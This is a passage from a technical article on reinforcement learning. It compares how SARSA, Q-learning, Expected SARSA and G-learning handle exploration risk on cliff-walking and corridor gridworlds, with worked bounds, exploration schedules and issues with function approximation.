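εL/(1−γ) + 2(1−ε)γδ/(1−γ)

The first term, the *bias*, is what the agent loses even with exact values. If an agent follows the optimal policy but makes a share ε of its moves at random, it loses εL(s) on average at each step from state s compared with perfect play. This loss is at most εL. With discounting, an endless sequence of steps counts as 1/(1−γ) steps, so the total loss is at most εL/(1−γ). The exploration-conscious policy does at least as well as this agent by definition, so the same limit applies to it.

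To apply this to the corridor, set γ = 0.99, C = 100 and ε = 0.1. A random action does most harm on the last square, where perfect play would cost 1. Three of the four actions lead to safety and one costs 100, so L = 99/4 = 24.75. The bias term is

0.1 × 24.75 / 0.01 ≈ 248

The actual loss is much smaller, about 20. With this discount factor, the corridor is worth −29.8 to the exploring agent and −9.6 to a perfect one.

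Most of the gap comes from the factor 1/(1−γ), which is equivalent to counting 100 steps beside the pit. On average, the agent takes only 8.6 discounted steps there before it gets through or falls, and it loses about 2.4 points on each, which gives the 20. The bound would be closer in a task where the agent is always next to the hazard.

If a detour of 4 extra steps is available, the exploration-conscious agent takes it and loses only 3.6 points. The bound stays at 248 because L still includes the corridor squares that the agent's greedy route no longer passes through. The corridor formula is therefore much better for choosing between the two routes, and the bound is no use for that. The bound is still tighter than the standard general-purpose one, which Shani and colleagues give as εR/(1−γ)², where R is the range of the rewards. For the corridor, the standard bound is 100,000.

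The second term, the *sensitivity*, accounts for errors in the estimates. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an error of one point anywhere in the values could lower the return by up to 178 points, or up to 198 without exploration. The term shrinks as ε grows because errors in the estimates don't affect the random moves.

Exploration therefore raises the bias term and lowers the sensitivity term. Beside a pit, going from ε = 0 to ε = 0.1 worsens the bound unless the estimates are off by more than about 12.5 points, because it adds 248 points of bias and removes only about 20 points of sensitivity for each point of error. Both terms are worst cases, so the 12.5-point threshold isn't a recommendation for setting ε. Shani and colleagues also say they did not prove that the exploration-conscious problem is easier to solve than the original one.

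### When caution keeps the agent from the goal

The bias can be severe when the only way to the goal is dangerous. Shani and colleagues built a version of the cliff task, *T-Cliff-Walking*, in which a barrier divides the maze and leaves one narrow passage between the two sides. The agent starts on the left. Reaching the goal on the right gives a reward of +1, while a fall gives −1 and ends the episode. The first three squares along the cliff give a small reward on each visit, which would total at most 0.01 even if the agent collected it forever.

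An exploration rate of 0.1 worked badly because the agent has to explore a lot to get through the passage, so the researchers raised it to 0.3. At that rate, the exploration-conscious policy is to stay on the left and never try for the goal, because the exploration rate, which corresponds to the slip probability in the corridor, is so high that giving up is worth more than going on.

They then used prior knowledge of where L(s) is large to lower the exploration rate to 0.1 in the passage and the two states around it, leaving it at 0.3 everywhere else. When the rate varies by state, the bias depends on the largest product ε(s)L(s), so exploring heavily on open ground adds little bias as long as the agent explores less where a random move does the most harm. Over 2,000 runs for each algorithm, the change improved the performance of the exploration-conscious methods but did not help Q-learning,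 whose target ignores the exploration rate.

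## Running the cliff-walking comparison and reading the results

The maze with the barrier is a harder version of an older task, Example 6.6 in Sutton and Barto's textbook. SARSA's reputation for caution comes largely from this example. It is small enough to program in an afternoon, and one can calculate most of its results without running it.

### The task and its settings

The grid has four rows and twelve columns. S is the start, G is the goal and X marks the cliff.

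```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  G
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move off the grid leaves it where it is. Each move gives a reward of −1, except a move onto the cliff, which gives −100 and returns the agent to S. The episode ends only at G, so an agent can fall several times in one episode. Both algorithms train for 500 episodes, using γ = 1 and an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1.

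Sutton and Barto do not state the step size for this example, so people who repeat it have to guess. An exercise sheet from DTU, the Technical University of Denmark, uses 0.5 because that value appears one page earlier in the textbook. A script by Weatherwax (2007) uses 0.1 and starts every action value at zero, which is optimistic because all the true values are negative.

In the published result, Q-learning learns the 13-move route along the edge and SARSA learns a 17-move route along the top row. Once learning has settled, SARSA earns about −25 per episode and Q-learning about −50, judging by eye from the graph. The DTU sheet assumes that these curves average quite a few runs, but an earlier caption, reproduced in lecture slides from McGill (2026), describes them as smoothed curves from a single run.

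### Checking the Q-learning curve by hand

An agent on the edge route can fall from eleven squares. On S, "right" leads onto the cliff, and on ten squares of the row above, "down" does. With ε = 0.1 the chance of a fall is 0.025 on each, so the share of attempts that fail is

1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 24%

The agent keeps trying until it gets through, which takes 1/0.757 = 1.32 attempts on average, or 0.32 falls per episode. Each failed attempt also includes about five ordinary moves before the fall. The average cost of an episode is then

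13 + 0.32 × 100 + 0.32 × 5 ≈ 47

This leaves out wasted moves. After a random step up, the agent can go straight back down to the edge or carry on along the row above. Both routes to the goal are equally short, so Q-learning's values don't favour either. Solving the value equations for every square gives an average return of −52 if the agent always goes back down and −46 if it carries on. The published −50 lies between the two, so the falls are enough to explain Q-learning's poor return during training.

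Returns from single episodes vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 70 points on the edge route. An average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 22, nearly as large as the gap between the two curves. Over several hundred episodes the standard error drops to 3 or 4, so one run is enough to show that SARSA earns more during training, but it is much weaker evidence about which of two safe routes SARSA prefers.

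### The middle row or the top row

The middle row, between the top row and the row along the edge, gives a route of 15 moves. An agent on it falls only if it slips twice in succession. With ε = 0.1, the same equations give a return per episode of −20.7 for the middle row and −21.6 for the top row.

The agent loses an average of 1.21 points per step to the right along the middle row and 1.10 along the top row. It loses more on the middle row because a slip down puts it at the edge, where it needs a move to get back and may fall first. Over eleven steps, the agent loses about 1.3 fewer points on the top row, but it loses about 2.2 on the extra move up and the extra move down. The exploration-conscious policy for this grid therefore uses the middle row, and the published SARSA route is slightly worse than the best. By ε = 0.2 the top row is better, because the chance of two slips in a row grows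 with the square of the exploration rate.

Singh and colleagues' convergence theorem implies that SARSA should end up on the middle row if its step sizes shrink suitably and it trains for long enough. In practice it often doesn't. In Weatherwax (2005), SARSA still learned to follow the row furthest from the cliff after 10,000 episodes.

The gap of 0.9 points is tiny compared with the standard deviation of one episode's return, which is about 20 points on either safe route. An experimenter would need around 10,000 episodes on each route to measure the gap reliably. SARSA's estimate of it is far noisier than an average over that many episodes, because a fixed step size gives most of the weight to recent updates.

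The noise probably also favours the top row. When an agent slips from the middle row to the edge and then falls, the large penalty can lower the middle row's values within a few visits. With a step size of 0.5, one such update can make "right" look worse than "up". The agent then leaves the middle row and tries "right" there again only when a random draw selects it. The same thing can happen on the top row, but it takes one more slip. Errors therefore push the agent upwards more often than back down. No published experiment seems to test this, which would require many runs at several step sizes, recording the final route each time.

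### Three ways to score the same agent

Reports of this experiment use at least three measures, often without specifying which. They include the return while the agent is exploring (online performance), the return of the final greedy policy with exploration switched off, and the number of falls. The table gives calculated values for an agent that has settled on each route, with ε = 0.1 in the last two columns.

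| Route | Return without exploration | Return while exploring | Falls per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | −13 | −46 to −52 | about 32 |
| Middle row | −15 | −20.7 | 3.6 |
| Top row | −17 | −21.6 | 3.0 |

Which algorithm scores higher depends on when rewards are measured. SARSA scores at least 25 points higher during training, but once the experimenter switches exploration off afterwards, Q-learning's route scores 4 points higher than SARSA's.

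The middle row earns a higher return than the top row despite having about 20% more falls, because SARSA weighs falls against steps according to their rewards. At −100 per fall, saving two moves outweighs the slightly higher risk. If falls matter for their own sake, for example because each one damages a robot, an experimenter should count them separately instead of inferring them from the return.

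Most of the remaining falls on the two safe routes happen from the start square. Every attempt begins there, next to the cliff, so the agent falls from it nearly three times per 100 episodes whichever route it takes.

### Step size and length of training

van Seijen and colleagues carried out the most thorough published test of this task, and Sutton and Barto include its results in their second edition. The researchers compared SARSA, Expected SARSA and Q-learning at step sizes from 0.1 to 1, with ε = 0.1. For early learning they averaged the return over the first 100 episodes, in 50,000 runs. For long-run performance they averaged it over 100,000 episodes, in 10 runs. That amounts to 5 million and 1 million episodes for each algorithm and step size.

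Expected SARSA had the highest average return at every step size. Over the first 100 episodes it did best with a step size of 1, which it can use because its targets have no noise. Over 100,000 episodes the step size made no difference to Expected SARSA or Q-learning, since both had settled long before the end.

Over 100,000 episodes, SARSA came close to Expected SARSA only with a step size of 0.1. With large step sizes, the agent got worse with practice, and its average over all 100,000 episodes was lower than over the first 100. The researchers attribute this to SARSA's action values diverging at large step sizes. The policy at first improves on random movement, then deteriorates as the estimates move further from the true values.

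This effect is stronger than the scatter calculated earlier for a single square. That calculation held the next square's values constant, so the estimate varied around a fixed mean. On a whole grid, each square's estimate feeds into its neighbours' targets, so errors can build on one another. A small step size avoids this but slows early learning, and Sutton and Barto conclude that no single step size gives SARSA both good short-term and good long-term performance. Someone who repeats Example 6.6 with a step size of 0.5 may therefore get a convincing graph at 500 episodes but a worse agent at 100,000.

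Over the first 100 episodes, Q-learning's best step size was below 1, which surprised the researchers because its targets contain no sampling noise either. They suggest that Q-learning first finds routes that detour away from the cliff, then shortens them until it walks along the edge. A slightly smaller step size delays the move to the edge, so the agent spends more of those episodes on safer routes. If this is right, Q-learning's return during training falls as its greedy policy improves.

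The number of runs leaves little doubt about the averages. However, the study tests only one exploration rate on this grid, and its cliff results give only the returns earned while exploring, not which row Expected SARSA chose or how often it fell. Expected SARSA avoids the noise in the sampled next action, so recording its final route would be a good test of whether that noise causes SARSA to take the top row.

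### What the replications add

In replications, Q-learning consistently goes along the cliff edge and SARSA keeps away from it. Most replications are teaching material, and few give enough detail to count as independent evidence for anything more specific.

Weatherwax trained Q-learning for ten million episodes, a thousand times as many as SARSA, and it still took the path along the cliff edge, so longer training does not make Q-learning cautious. He also noticed that its greedy actions looked strange on squares far from the route, because the agent rarely visits them and has poor estimates there. An arrow on a policy map is weak evidence unless the agent has visited that square often. His script also leaves out moves into the wall on border squares, which the textbook version allows, so the probability of each random action there differs slightly from the original.

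The replication code in *Numerical Computing with Python* averages over runs and over successive episodes, which is reasonable, but it also replaces any return below −100 with −100, so an episode with three falls counts the same as an episode with one. On the simple count above, 76% of Q-learning's episodes have no fall and return −13, and the code would record the other 24% as −100. Q-learning's average is then about −34 instead of −47. SARSA's average barely changes, because its agent seldom falls. Clipping therefore removes roughly half of the gap between the two algorithms that the experiment is meant to show.

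Zhong (2024), in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, reports the usual two routes but doesn't give the number of runs, the step size or the exploration rate. The paper first describes Q-learning's reward curve as settling at a high value and SARSA's at a low one, but later says that Q-learning's reward will be lower than SARSA's because the agent sometimes falls. The first statement would fit the greedy policies and the second fits the return while exploring, but the paper presents both as descriptions of training. It also says that the program explores when a random number is *larger* than ε. Taken literally, with ε = 0.1, this rule would make the agent move at random 90% of the time.

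Some papers change the task. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses a version in which a fall ends the episode and reaching the goal earns +50. The grid is ten columns wide, so a perfect attempt takes eleven moves and returns +40, instead of −13 in the standard version. An agent can fall at most once per episode, and when it falls it loses 100 points and misses the goal reward. Readers can compare the routes that agents learn in the two versions, but the returns and the numbers of falls per episode are on different scales.

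### A game with a careful action

The small domain from artint.info, in which SARSA reversed Q-learning's choice of first move, is a useful second test because it also contains ordinary bad luck. UBC's *Intelligent Systems (AI-2)* (2021), a set of lecture slides, gives its rules. There are six states:

```
s4  s5
s2  s3
s0  s1
```

Moving left from s4 gives a reward of +10 and returns the agent to s0, and the game continues indefinitely. Moving left from s2 hits a wall and gives −100, while hitting any of the other marked walls gives −1. From s0, the agent can take the short route up through s2 or go right and climb the other column.

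The agent can move up with either an ordinary action or a careful one. The ordinary action moves it up 80% of the time, left 10% and right 10%. The careful action always moves it up but carries a penalty of 1. In s2, the ordinary action therefore has a 10% chance of hitting the high-penalty wall, even if the agent never explores.

artint.info gives these action values, with the exploration rate in the column headings:

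| State and action | Q-learning | SARSA, 10% | SARSA, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, up | 23.28 | 13.95 | 7.9 |
| s0, right | 19.48 | 13.04 | 9.27 |
| s2, careful up | 26.86 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| s2, ordinary up | 16.9 | 8.93 | 4.43 |

In s2, both algorithms assign the careful action a higher value, by about 10 points in each case. Q-learning accounts for a risk that comes from the environment, as it did with the robot's faulty motor in the previous section.

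The agent's first move depends on the risk from its own exploration. In s2, an agent that makes 20% of its moves at random chooses "left" by accident on 5% of visits and loses 5 points on average as a result. At this exploration rate SARSA goes right from s0, and at 10% it goes up, as Q-learning does. Interpolating between the two columns puts the switch at about 14%. SARSA's route depends on the exploration rate here as it did in the corridor, although this game has no detour around a cliff.

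UBC reports the same reversal in action values after 40 million iterations, with SARSA exploring 20% of the time. Its figures are lower than those on artint.info (Q-learning values "up" in s0 at 19.1 instead of 23.28), so the two versions probably differ in some rule or reward. If either set is consistent, the value of "left" in s4 should equal 10 plus the discounted value of the best action in s0. With γ = 0.9, the artint.info figures give 10 + 0.9 × 23.28 = 30.95, which matches the listed value. UBC's give 27.2 against a listed 26.8, so its estimates had not settled completely even after 40 million iterations. The game supports the claim about routes, but it can't support one about accidents because neither source reports rewards during training or how often the agent hit the wall.

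### An off-policy method that avoids the edge

The experiments so far might suggest that only on-policy methods learn to keep away from the cliff. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, found an exception. Their method, G-learning, is off-policy, but its update target uses a "soft" maximum instead of the ordinary one. With equal prior weight on all actions, the term for the next state is

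(1/β) × log( average of exp(β × value) over all next actions )

The parameter β controls how much the target favours the best action. When β is close to 0, the result is the plain average over all actions, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. On the example square with values of −10, −12, −12 and −100, it changes as follows:

| β | Soft maximum |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | −33.5 |
| 0.01 | −27.2 |
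| 0.25 | −12.4 |
| very large | −10 |

So with a small β, the target is lower than SARSA's average target for an agent that explores 10% of the time. The agent learns as if it were going to move almost at random, so it keeps well away from places where random moves can lead to large penalties. This caution near the cliff is a side effect of starting with β at zero, which Fox and colleagues do because early estimates are unreliable and a hard maximum tends to pick overestimated actions.

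The comparison tested G-learning, Q-learning and Expected SARSA on a cliff grid, using ε = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and 100 runs of 250,000 steps. Q-learning quickly settled near the edge and occasionally fell. Expected SARSA learned to avoid the edge, and G-learning avoided it even better. Each agent was scored by the value of the policy it followed while exploring, the measure that favours caution.

Two details limit the comparison. The penalty for a fall was only 5 points plus the return to the start, so the result does not show how G-learning would do with a penalty of 100. The researchers also chose how fast β should grow by trying several rates in preliminary runs and keeping the one with the lowest cost, but they describe no similar tuning for the other two methods.

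G-learning's caution also differs from SARSA's in how long it lasts. SARSA prefers a safer route for as long as the agent explores. In the cliff experiment, G-learning's β rose by one millionth per step and reached 0.25 at the end. If β keeps rising, G-learning turns into Q-learning and should return to the edge, even if the agent still makes a tenth of its moves at random.

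## Setting the exploration rate and choosing what to deploy

SARSA's caution comes from its exploration, so the exploration rate ε influences which route the agent learns. The designer can hold ε constant, lower it during training, or give each state its own rate. The designer must also choose what to deploy after training, because an agent in use may no longer make random moves, and the route it learned while making them may no longer be the best one.

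### Keeping the rate constant

SARSA with a constant ε converges to the exploration-conscious policy. The proof by Singh and colleagues covers any rule that gives each action a fixed probability based on its rank by value, as the ε-greedy policy does. They assume that γ is below 1, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the undiscounted corridor, but setting γ to 0.999 would barely change the corridor's figures.

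They point out that the result is somewhat self-contradictory. The step sizes must shrink to zero for the values to converge, so in the limit the agent still explores and still falls, but can no longer learn from its falls. If the programmer also keeps the step size fixed, the agent can adapt when someone fills in the pit, but its estimates never converge.

Constant exploration does little harm where there is no hazard. In Sutton and Barto's "windy gridworld", a crosswind pushes the agent off course, every move earns a reward of −1, and there is nothing to fall into. SARSA with ε = 0.1 found the shortest route, 15 moves, well before its 8,000th move of training, but random moves kept its average episode at about 17 moves. Turning exploration off would save about two moves per episode and leave the route unchanged.

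### Lowering the rate to zero

For SARSA to reach the ordinary optimal policy, its exploration has to fade to zero. Singh and colleagues call a policy *GLIE*, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often and becomes greedy in the limit. Under a GLIE policy, with values stored in a table and suitable step sizes, SARSA's values converge to the optimal ones and its behaviour converges to an optimal policy.

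Their proof writes SARSA's target as Q-learning's target plus an extra term:

γ [ Q(s′, a′) − maxᵦ Q(s′, b) ]

This term is zero when the agent draws the greedy action and zero or negative otherwise. To show that SARSA's values stay bounded, Singh and colleagues compare them with those of two versions of Q-learning that update the same entries in the same order, one using the maximum over next actions and the other the minimum. Since the values are bounded and non-greedy draws become ever rarer, the average of the extra term shrinks to zero. Q-learning's convergence then carries over to SARSA.

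On the example square beside the cliff, the extra term averages −23.5ε. At ε = 0.1 this gives the 2.35-point gap found earlier, and at ε = 0.01 the gap is only 0.235 points. SARSA's caution comes entirely from this term, so the proof that SARSA finds the optimal policy depends on the caution disappearing.

One GLIE schedule is ε = c/n, where n counts the agent's visits to the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. It meets the first condition because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though extremely slowly. With c = 0.9 and four actions, the agent tries a given non-greedy action an average of 1.7 times in its first thousand visits to a state and 3.2 times in its first million. Ten tries would take about 10¹⁹ visits, so the guarantee, though correct, isn't useful for a run of ordinary length.

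Sutton and Barto suggest ε = 1/t. If all states share a single t, the first condition can fail on squares that the agent reaches only by a random move, because it reaches them more and more rarely and its exploration rate is lower each time. If t counts episodes, the expected number of random tries of a given action on such a square is the sum of 1/(16t²), or about 0.1, however long training lasts. Counting visits separately for each state avoids this problem.

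Singh and colleagues also give a GLIE version of *Boltzmann exploration*, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). They set β to the logarithm of the number of visits to the state, divided by the gap between the best and worst action values there. Unlike an ε-greedy agent, a Boltzmann agent makes fewer fatal slips once it has learned how bad the fall is. After 1,000 visits to the square beside the cliff, it steps off about once in 2,700 visits, compared with once in 40 for ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. It still chooses "up" or "left" 63% of the time, because those actions are only two points worse than "right".

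### Why the agent may stay on the detour

Programmers often use a simpler schedule that lowers ε linearly to zero. Suppose ε falls from 0.1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes in the ten-square corridor, with a penalty of 100 and a detour of 4 extra steps. The table gives the correct values of the two routes as ε falls. Its last column assumes that one of the four actions at the fork leads onto the edge and that the agent currently prefers the detour.

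| Episode | ε | Edge | Detour | Expected further trips along the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −31.1 | −14 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 0.05 | −21.2 | −14 | 3.1 |
| 800 | 0.02 | −14.6 | −14 | 0.5 |
| 827 | 0.017 | −14.0 | −14 | 0.4 |
| 900 | 0.01 | −12.3 | −14 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −10 | −14 | 0 |

From about episode 827 the edge is the better route, even though the agent is still exploring. The agent's estimates are unlikely to show this in time, because its values for the edge come mostly from early trips, when it slipped more often. It can correct them only by returning to the edge, and it has roughly a 30% chance of doing so at all in the last 173 episodes.

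A single trip would not be enough anyway, because one-step updates carry a correction back only one square per trip, as they did on the ledge. Even with a step size of 1 and no noise, the agent needs at least nine trips before its estimate for the edge rises from −31.1 to above −14. If the programmer held ε at 0.01 instead of lowering it to zero, the agent would enter the edge once in 400 episodes, so the route would take about 4,000 episodes or more to change.

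This agent will therefore probably finish training on the detour and stay there, since it no longer explores. The straight-line schedule isn't GLIE, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply. The training curve wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent reaches the goal every time with a steady return of −14. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning algorithms can converge to suboptimal policies without any diagnostic sign.

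Outdated estimates are an unreliable way to keep the agent on the detour, because a longer run or a few lucky trips could send it back to the edge. A more dependable way is to use Expected SARSA off-policy, fixing ε at 0.1 in its target while the agent explores less and less. The values then always describe an agent that makes a tenth of its moves at random, so the detour remains the better route.

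Shani and colleagues also keep the rate constant in their exploration-conscious methods. They note that people usually choose a decay schedule by trial and error and that it isn't clear how to set one.

### Giving each state its own rate

Singh and colleagues' convergence argument for a constant ε works one state at a time, so it should also hold when each state has its own constant ε. SARSA then finds the best policy for an agent that explores at those rates.

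The c/n schedule also varies by state, but it gives a cautious agent its highest exploration rate on the squares it has learned to avoid, where a random move does the most harm. With c = 0.9, an agent that has passed the fork 1,000 times explores there at a rate of 0.0009, while its rate on an edge square it has visited only ten times is still 0.09.

A designer who knows where the hazard is can instead lower the exploration rate there. Shani and colleagues did this by hand in their T-shaped maze, reducing the rate from 0.3 to 0.1 around the narrow passage.

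In that maze, the passage is the only way to the goal. Where there is a detour, lowering the exploration rate beside the hazard can cause more accidents. With ε = 0.1 everywhere in the corridor, the agent prefers the detour. It enters the edge by accident once in 40 episodes and falls about 0.6 times per 100 episodes. If ε is lowered to 0.01 on the ten edge squares only, the edge is worth −12.3, so SARSA switches to it and falls about 2.5 times per 100 episodes. Each step beside the pit is ten times safer, but the agent takes so many more of them that it falls about four times as often.

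This improves the reward from −14 to −12.3. If the designer wants fewer falls, the fixed rate in Expected SARSA's target helps here too. With 0.1 in the target and an actual rate of 0.01 on the edge, the agent keeps to the detour, slips less when it strays, and falls about once in 1,600 episodes.

### Choosing a route for the way the agent will act

Whether a cautious policy is worth deploying depends on how the agent will carry it out. The table compares the corridor's returns calculated earlier, again ignoring wasted moves on the detour.

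| Route | No random actions | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | −10 | −31.1 |
| Hazard-free detour | −14 | −14 |

An agent that keeps learning after deployment, and so keeps exploring at this rate, should take the detour, which earns 17.1 points more per episode. If the agent stops exploring and carries out every command correctly, the detour earns 4 points less per episode.

A deployed robot may also slip for other reasons, such as a worn motor. If the motor slipped in the same way during training, Q-learning already accounts for the slips. SARSA's extra caution is useful when the slips are new, for example when the programmer trained the agent in a simulator with perfect motors. In this corridor, the detour is better if more than about 1.7% of the robot's moves will be random.

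The designer may not know whether such a fault will occur. Suppose there is a probability p that the robot will make a tenth of its moves at random, and that otherwise it will make no random moves. The edge then has an expected return of −10 − 21.1p, which is worse than −14 when p is above 19%. A designer who thinks the probability is lower than 19% should choose the edge, unless a fall does more harm than its penalty of 100 reflects.

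If the agent will act greedily and reliably once deployed, Q-learning is the more direct way to find the best route. Its value for the edge tends towards −10 at any exploration rate, so it doesn't have to unlearn earlier caution as ε decreases. Falls during training do no damage in a simulator, so there is little reason to accept the detour.

On a real robot, those falls during training matter. Once Q-learning has settled on the route along the edge, 500 further training episodes at ε = 0.1 bring about 112 falls and earn roughly 8,500 fewer points than SARSA's detour. After deployment, the shorter route earns 4 more points per episode, so it takes about 2,100 episodes to make up the difference. In this corridor, training with Q-learning is therefore worthwhile if the agent will run at least 4.3 episodes after deployment for each such training episode.

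A programmer could also apply both updates to the same experience. The agent acts on SARSA's table and keeps to the detour, while Q-learning's rule updates a second table from the same moves. At ε = 0.1, the agent makes about ten trips along the edge in 400 episodes and falls two or three times, whereas an agent acting on Q-learning's table would fall about 90 times. Values need roughly ten trips at minimum to spread back along ten squares, so in practice the second table would probably need more episodes. These figures are calculated for an idealised corridor, not measured in an experiment.

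### Turning exploration off after training

Switching to greedy behaviour after training can make an agent perform worse. For example, if its greedy action in some state is to walk into a wall, it will stay there forever without random moves to get it out.

Shani and colleagues prove that this can't happen with an exploration-conscious policy. If a policy is optimal for an agent that makes a share ε of its moves at random, the agent does at least as well with that policy at any lower ε, including zero. In every state, the greedy action is worth at least as much as a random action is on average, so replacing random moves with greedy ones, as lowering ε does, can't reduce the agent's expected return. The total gain is the reduction in ε multiplied by the discounted sum of the greedy action's advantage over a random one in each state the agent passes through.

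With a penalty of 20 instead of 100, the exploration-conscious policy in the corridor follows the edge even at ε = 0.1. Turning exploration off then raises its return from −13.2 to −10.

The theorem compares one policy with itself, so it doesn't show that the policy is good to deploy. In the T-shaped maze, the policy that is best at ε = 0.3 still stays on the near side of the barrier after the random moves stop, even though the agent could then walk safely to the goal. The theorem also assumes exact values. Shani and colleagues say improvement isn't guaranteed before the values have converged, but in this maze acting greedily on the learned values did better.

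The gain also needn't grow steadily as exploration falls. Shani and colleagues give an example in which the first action leads to a state worth 0.8 for certain. The second leads to a state where the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. When the agent explores, it always takes the second action, which is also the wrong one in the second state. At an exploration rate of 0.25, the second state is worth 0.75, so the best policy chooses the action that leads to the first.

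Ignoring discounting, this policy earns 0.7875 at an exploration rate of 0.25, 0.81 at 0.1 and 0.8 at 0. At 0.1, the second state has become the better one, worth 0.9, and the agent still reaches it occasionally by accident, which never happens without exploration. As with the detour, the agent keeps a choice that was right at a high exploration rate after the rate has fallen.

For actions on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, programmers often explore by adding *Gaussian noise*, random amounts drawn from a bell curve, to the intended action. The guarantee then no longer holds in general. In Shani and colleagues' counterexample, the reward has two equal peaks, near −1 and +1, with a dip between them at 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best action to aim for is 0, because the noise often moves the action towards one of the peaks. Aiming there earns slightly more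 than 0.23 on average. Without the noise, the agent's action stays at 0 and earns less than 0.21, while aiming for either peak would earn about 0.29.

An ε-greedy agent takes its intended action on most moves, so that action has to be good in itself. An agent exploring with Gaussian noise almost never takes exactly the action it aims for, so the best action to aim for can be one that is itself poor, if the actions around it are good. Anyone who trains with Gaussian noise and plans to remove it therefore has to measure how the agent performs without the noise before deploying it.

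## Using exploration-aware updates with neural networks

A table needs an entry for every pair of state and action, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or the action is a steering angle. Programmers then replace the table with a function, usually a neural network, that calculates action values from a description of the state. The formula for SARSA's target stays the same, but one update changes the values of many states.

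### One fall changes the values of similar states

In the simplest case the function is linear. The programmer describes each pair of state and action by a few numbers called *features*, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and the agent learns a weight θ for each:

Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

After each move, SARSA adjusts every weight in proportion to its feature:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α φᵢ(s, a) [ target − Q(s, a) ]

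Suppose φ₁ is 1 for a move onto any narrow path, and φ₂ is 1 if the path also has an open drop beside it. The weights start at −11 and 0, so moves onto an open ledge and a fenced one are both worth −11. The agent then steps onto the open ledge and samples "down" as its next action, which gives a target of −101. With α = 0.1, both weights fall by 9. The move onto the open ledge is now worth −29 and the move onto the fenced one −20, even though the agent can't fall from the fenced ledge. A table would have lowered the open ledge's value to −20 and left the fenced one's at −11.

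If the agent keeps using both paths, the weights can settle near −11 and −2.35, which gives each path its correct value. Without a feature for the drop, both paths share a single weight, which ends up somewhere between −11 and −13.35, depending on how often the agent uses each path. The estimated value is then too low for the path with the fence and too high for the path with the drop. A deep network learns its own features, so the programmer can't easily tell in advance which states will share a penalty.

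### Why the route may never settle

The weights determine the agent's policy, which determines how often it takes each path and therefore how the weights are updated. This loop can keep SARSA's weights from converging. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) demonstrate this in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, using a small problem that Geoffrey Gordon devised in 1996. The agent's first action leads either to a state where its next reward is −2 or to one where it is −1. Each first action has its own weight, but the two later states share one.

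With ε = 0.1, an agent that prefers the worse action takes it 95% of the time, so the shared weight moves towards −1.95 and the worse action's value falls with it. The better action's value falls more slowly because the agent rarely tries it, so the better action becomes the greedy one. The shared weight then rises towards −1.05. The worse action's value rises more slowly, through occasional random tries, until the two values are nearly equal and noise reverses their order again.

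Researchers call this *chattering*. Gordon found that shrinking the step size only slows it down. In experiments from *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025), it eventually disappeared as the step sizes shrank, though a finite run can't rule out a very slow return. An agent with poorly chosen features could alternate in the same way between a cliff edge and a detour, so its final route would depend on when the programmer stops training.

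Convergence proofs exist for linear functions, but they exclude the ε-greedy policy. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that linear SARSA converges if every action keeps a minimum probability and the policy changes only slightly when the weights do. An ε-greedy policy violates the second condition. When two actions are nearly equal in value, a tiny update can raise one action's probability from 0.025 to 0.925. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) suggests that these jumps may explain chattering. Lowering exploration to zero doesn't help, because the policy then approaches the greedy one, which also jumps, so the tabular theorem for GLIE policies has no counterpart here.

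A smoother alternative is the *ε-softmax policy*, which explores uniformly with probability ε and otherwise picks actions by Boltzmann exploration. A higher *temperature* (1/β in the earlier notation) makes the policy change more gently. But Zhang and colleagues point out that when the values are bounded, a temperature high enough for the earlier proofs can make the policy almost uniformly random. Their own theorem allows sharper policies if the rewards are small. However, it shows only that the weights end up in a bounded region, which may be large, and doesn't cover how well the policies in that region perform.

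Linear Q-learning can do worse than SARSA because its weights can grow without limit. In a corrected version of their paper, Melo and colleagues give a condition under which it converges, but if the features have the same size for every action, the condition requires a discount factor below about 0.71. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) cites recent work in which linear Q-learning, like SARSA, stays within a bounded region if it explores with an ε-softmax policy and adapts the temperature.

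None of these proofs covers a deep network, whose features change during training. The network's policy can also be very unstable. *ES-C51* cites a finding that a single update to the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from screen images, changed the greedy action in around 10% of states.

### Next actions that are out of date

DQN and its successors store past moves in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, so the network can learn from each move many times. For Q-learning, each record needs the state, the action, the reward and the next state. SARSA also needs the next action, but the agent may have chosen the stored one long ago, under a policy that explored much more.

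The example square beside the cliff had values of −10 for "right", −12 for "up" and "left", and −100 for "down", which give a correct average target of −13.35 when ε = 0.1. If the agent moved entirely at random while filling the buffer, the stored next actions give an average target of −34.5. If ε fell steadily from 1 to 0.1 while the buffer filled, the average is about −23.9. In both cases, the network learns to avoid the cliff far more than the agent's current behaviour warrants, and its caution changes as old records drop out of the buffer.

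One remedy is *importance sampling*, which multiplies the next action's value by its current probability divided by its old one. For records made by choosing actions at random, the factor is 0.925/0.25 = 3.7 for "right" and 0.1 for each other action. The targets are then −38 for "right", −2.2 for "up" or "left" and −11 for "down". Their average is −13.35, the correct value, but their standard deviation is about 15 points. The programmer also has to store the old probabilities.

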